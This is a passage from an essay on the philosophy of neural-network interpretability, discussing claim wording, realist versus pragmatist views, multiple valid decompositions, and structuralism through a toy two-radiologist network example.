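Language models did the classifying, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the gap between wording and method, with a score of 0.56 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The share also depends on counting "encodes" as a claim on the top rung, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can recover the information. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", as in "the circuit", the share fell to 47 per cent. They say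 the study is evidence about wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable. It is also a small example of theory-ladenness, since people could read the same 50 papers and get different totals because they disagree about what "encodes" means.

The ladder helps realists and pragmatists understand each other. Both can accept that intervening on a direction changes how often a model refuses. A pragmatist can stop there, but a realist may go on to say that the model has a variable for refusal. The ladder shows that this claim needs evidence that the direction plays the same role in other contexts and fits with the rest of the computation.

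Pragmatists make no claim about what is inside a network, but they can still be wrong about which explanations work. Researchers could take pairs of explanations that do equally well on a set of practical tasks, where only one of each pair also matches the network's activations from layer to layer, and test them in new conditions. If the explanations that match the activations kept working and the others usually failed, ignoring internal structure would be bad advice even by a pragmatist's standards.

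### Several legitimate decompositions

Williams and colleagues take a position between realism and pragmatism. They doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, but they think that networks have real mechanisms and that one mechanism can contain others. In neuroscience, for example, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation and what is explained in another, which describes how channels in the cell's membrane open and close. They see causal abstraction as a precise version of this idea, since it can match algorithms at several levels of detail to the same network.

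Realists can accept most of this. Channels are parts of neurons, so the two don't compete, and a complete account of the brain would mention both. The existence of different levels doesn't by itself show that two incompatible decompositions can both be right. To show that, a pluralist needs two decompositions at the same level of detail, neither of which is part of the other.

The choice between *a* and *b* and their sum and difference is a small example of such a case, and a goal can sometimes settle it. Joshi and colleagues point out that different tasks require different amounts of detail about a representation. For a classifier, any set of axes will do as long as a flat boundary still separates the cases. To steer a model, it may be enough to know the region in which a group of related concepts lies, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual axes. In the radiologists'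 network, either description works for detecting disagreement, but someone who wants to ignore the first radiologist's lone reports, and can change only one number, needs *a*.

Joshi and colleagues also describe structuralism, an attempt to say what the different decompositions have in common. Structuralists hold that science discovers relations, and that the things related may remain unknown. Poincaré argued that certain relations survive when scientists change their minds about what exists. For instance, physicists kept the equations for how much light a surface reflects after they abandoned the ether, which was supposed to carry the light. For a network, a structuralist would count as a finding whatever stays the same across all the descriptions that fit the evidence, a set that Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class.

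For the radiologists' network, the set includes both pairs of variables. Every description in the set implies that the output is 1 exactly when the votes differ, and that the two internal numbers together reveal who reported the tumour. The descriptions differ on whether the network uses that information. A structuralist would report the first two claims as findings and treat any claim about use as a consequence of the chosen description.

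Which descriptions belong to the set depends on what an interpreter can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised, that nobody can tell apart by looking at them or weighing them, but that anyone can tell apart with a magnet. A new kind of experiment on a network could likewise distinguish descriptions that all previous interventions had failed to distinguish. For example, someone might train the radiologists' network further and see whether it more easily learns to change *a* alone or the difference alone. The two interpreters would still have to agree that ease of learning is relevant to what the network uses.

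So the structuralist's findings are neutral only between the theories considered so far, and only relative to the experiments considered so far. The same is true of most findings in physics, and few physicists see it as a problem. If a new experiment distinguished between descriptions that had seemed equivalent, that would not count against structuralism, because structuralists expect such results. It would count against structuralism if interpreters could prove that two descriptions agreed on every possible experiment and still had good grounds for saying that only one was true. Pluralists like Williams and colleagues should change their minds if, for a wide range of networks, the same decomposition proved best for controlling outputs, understanding generalisation and detecting deception.
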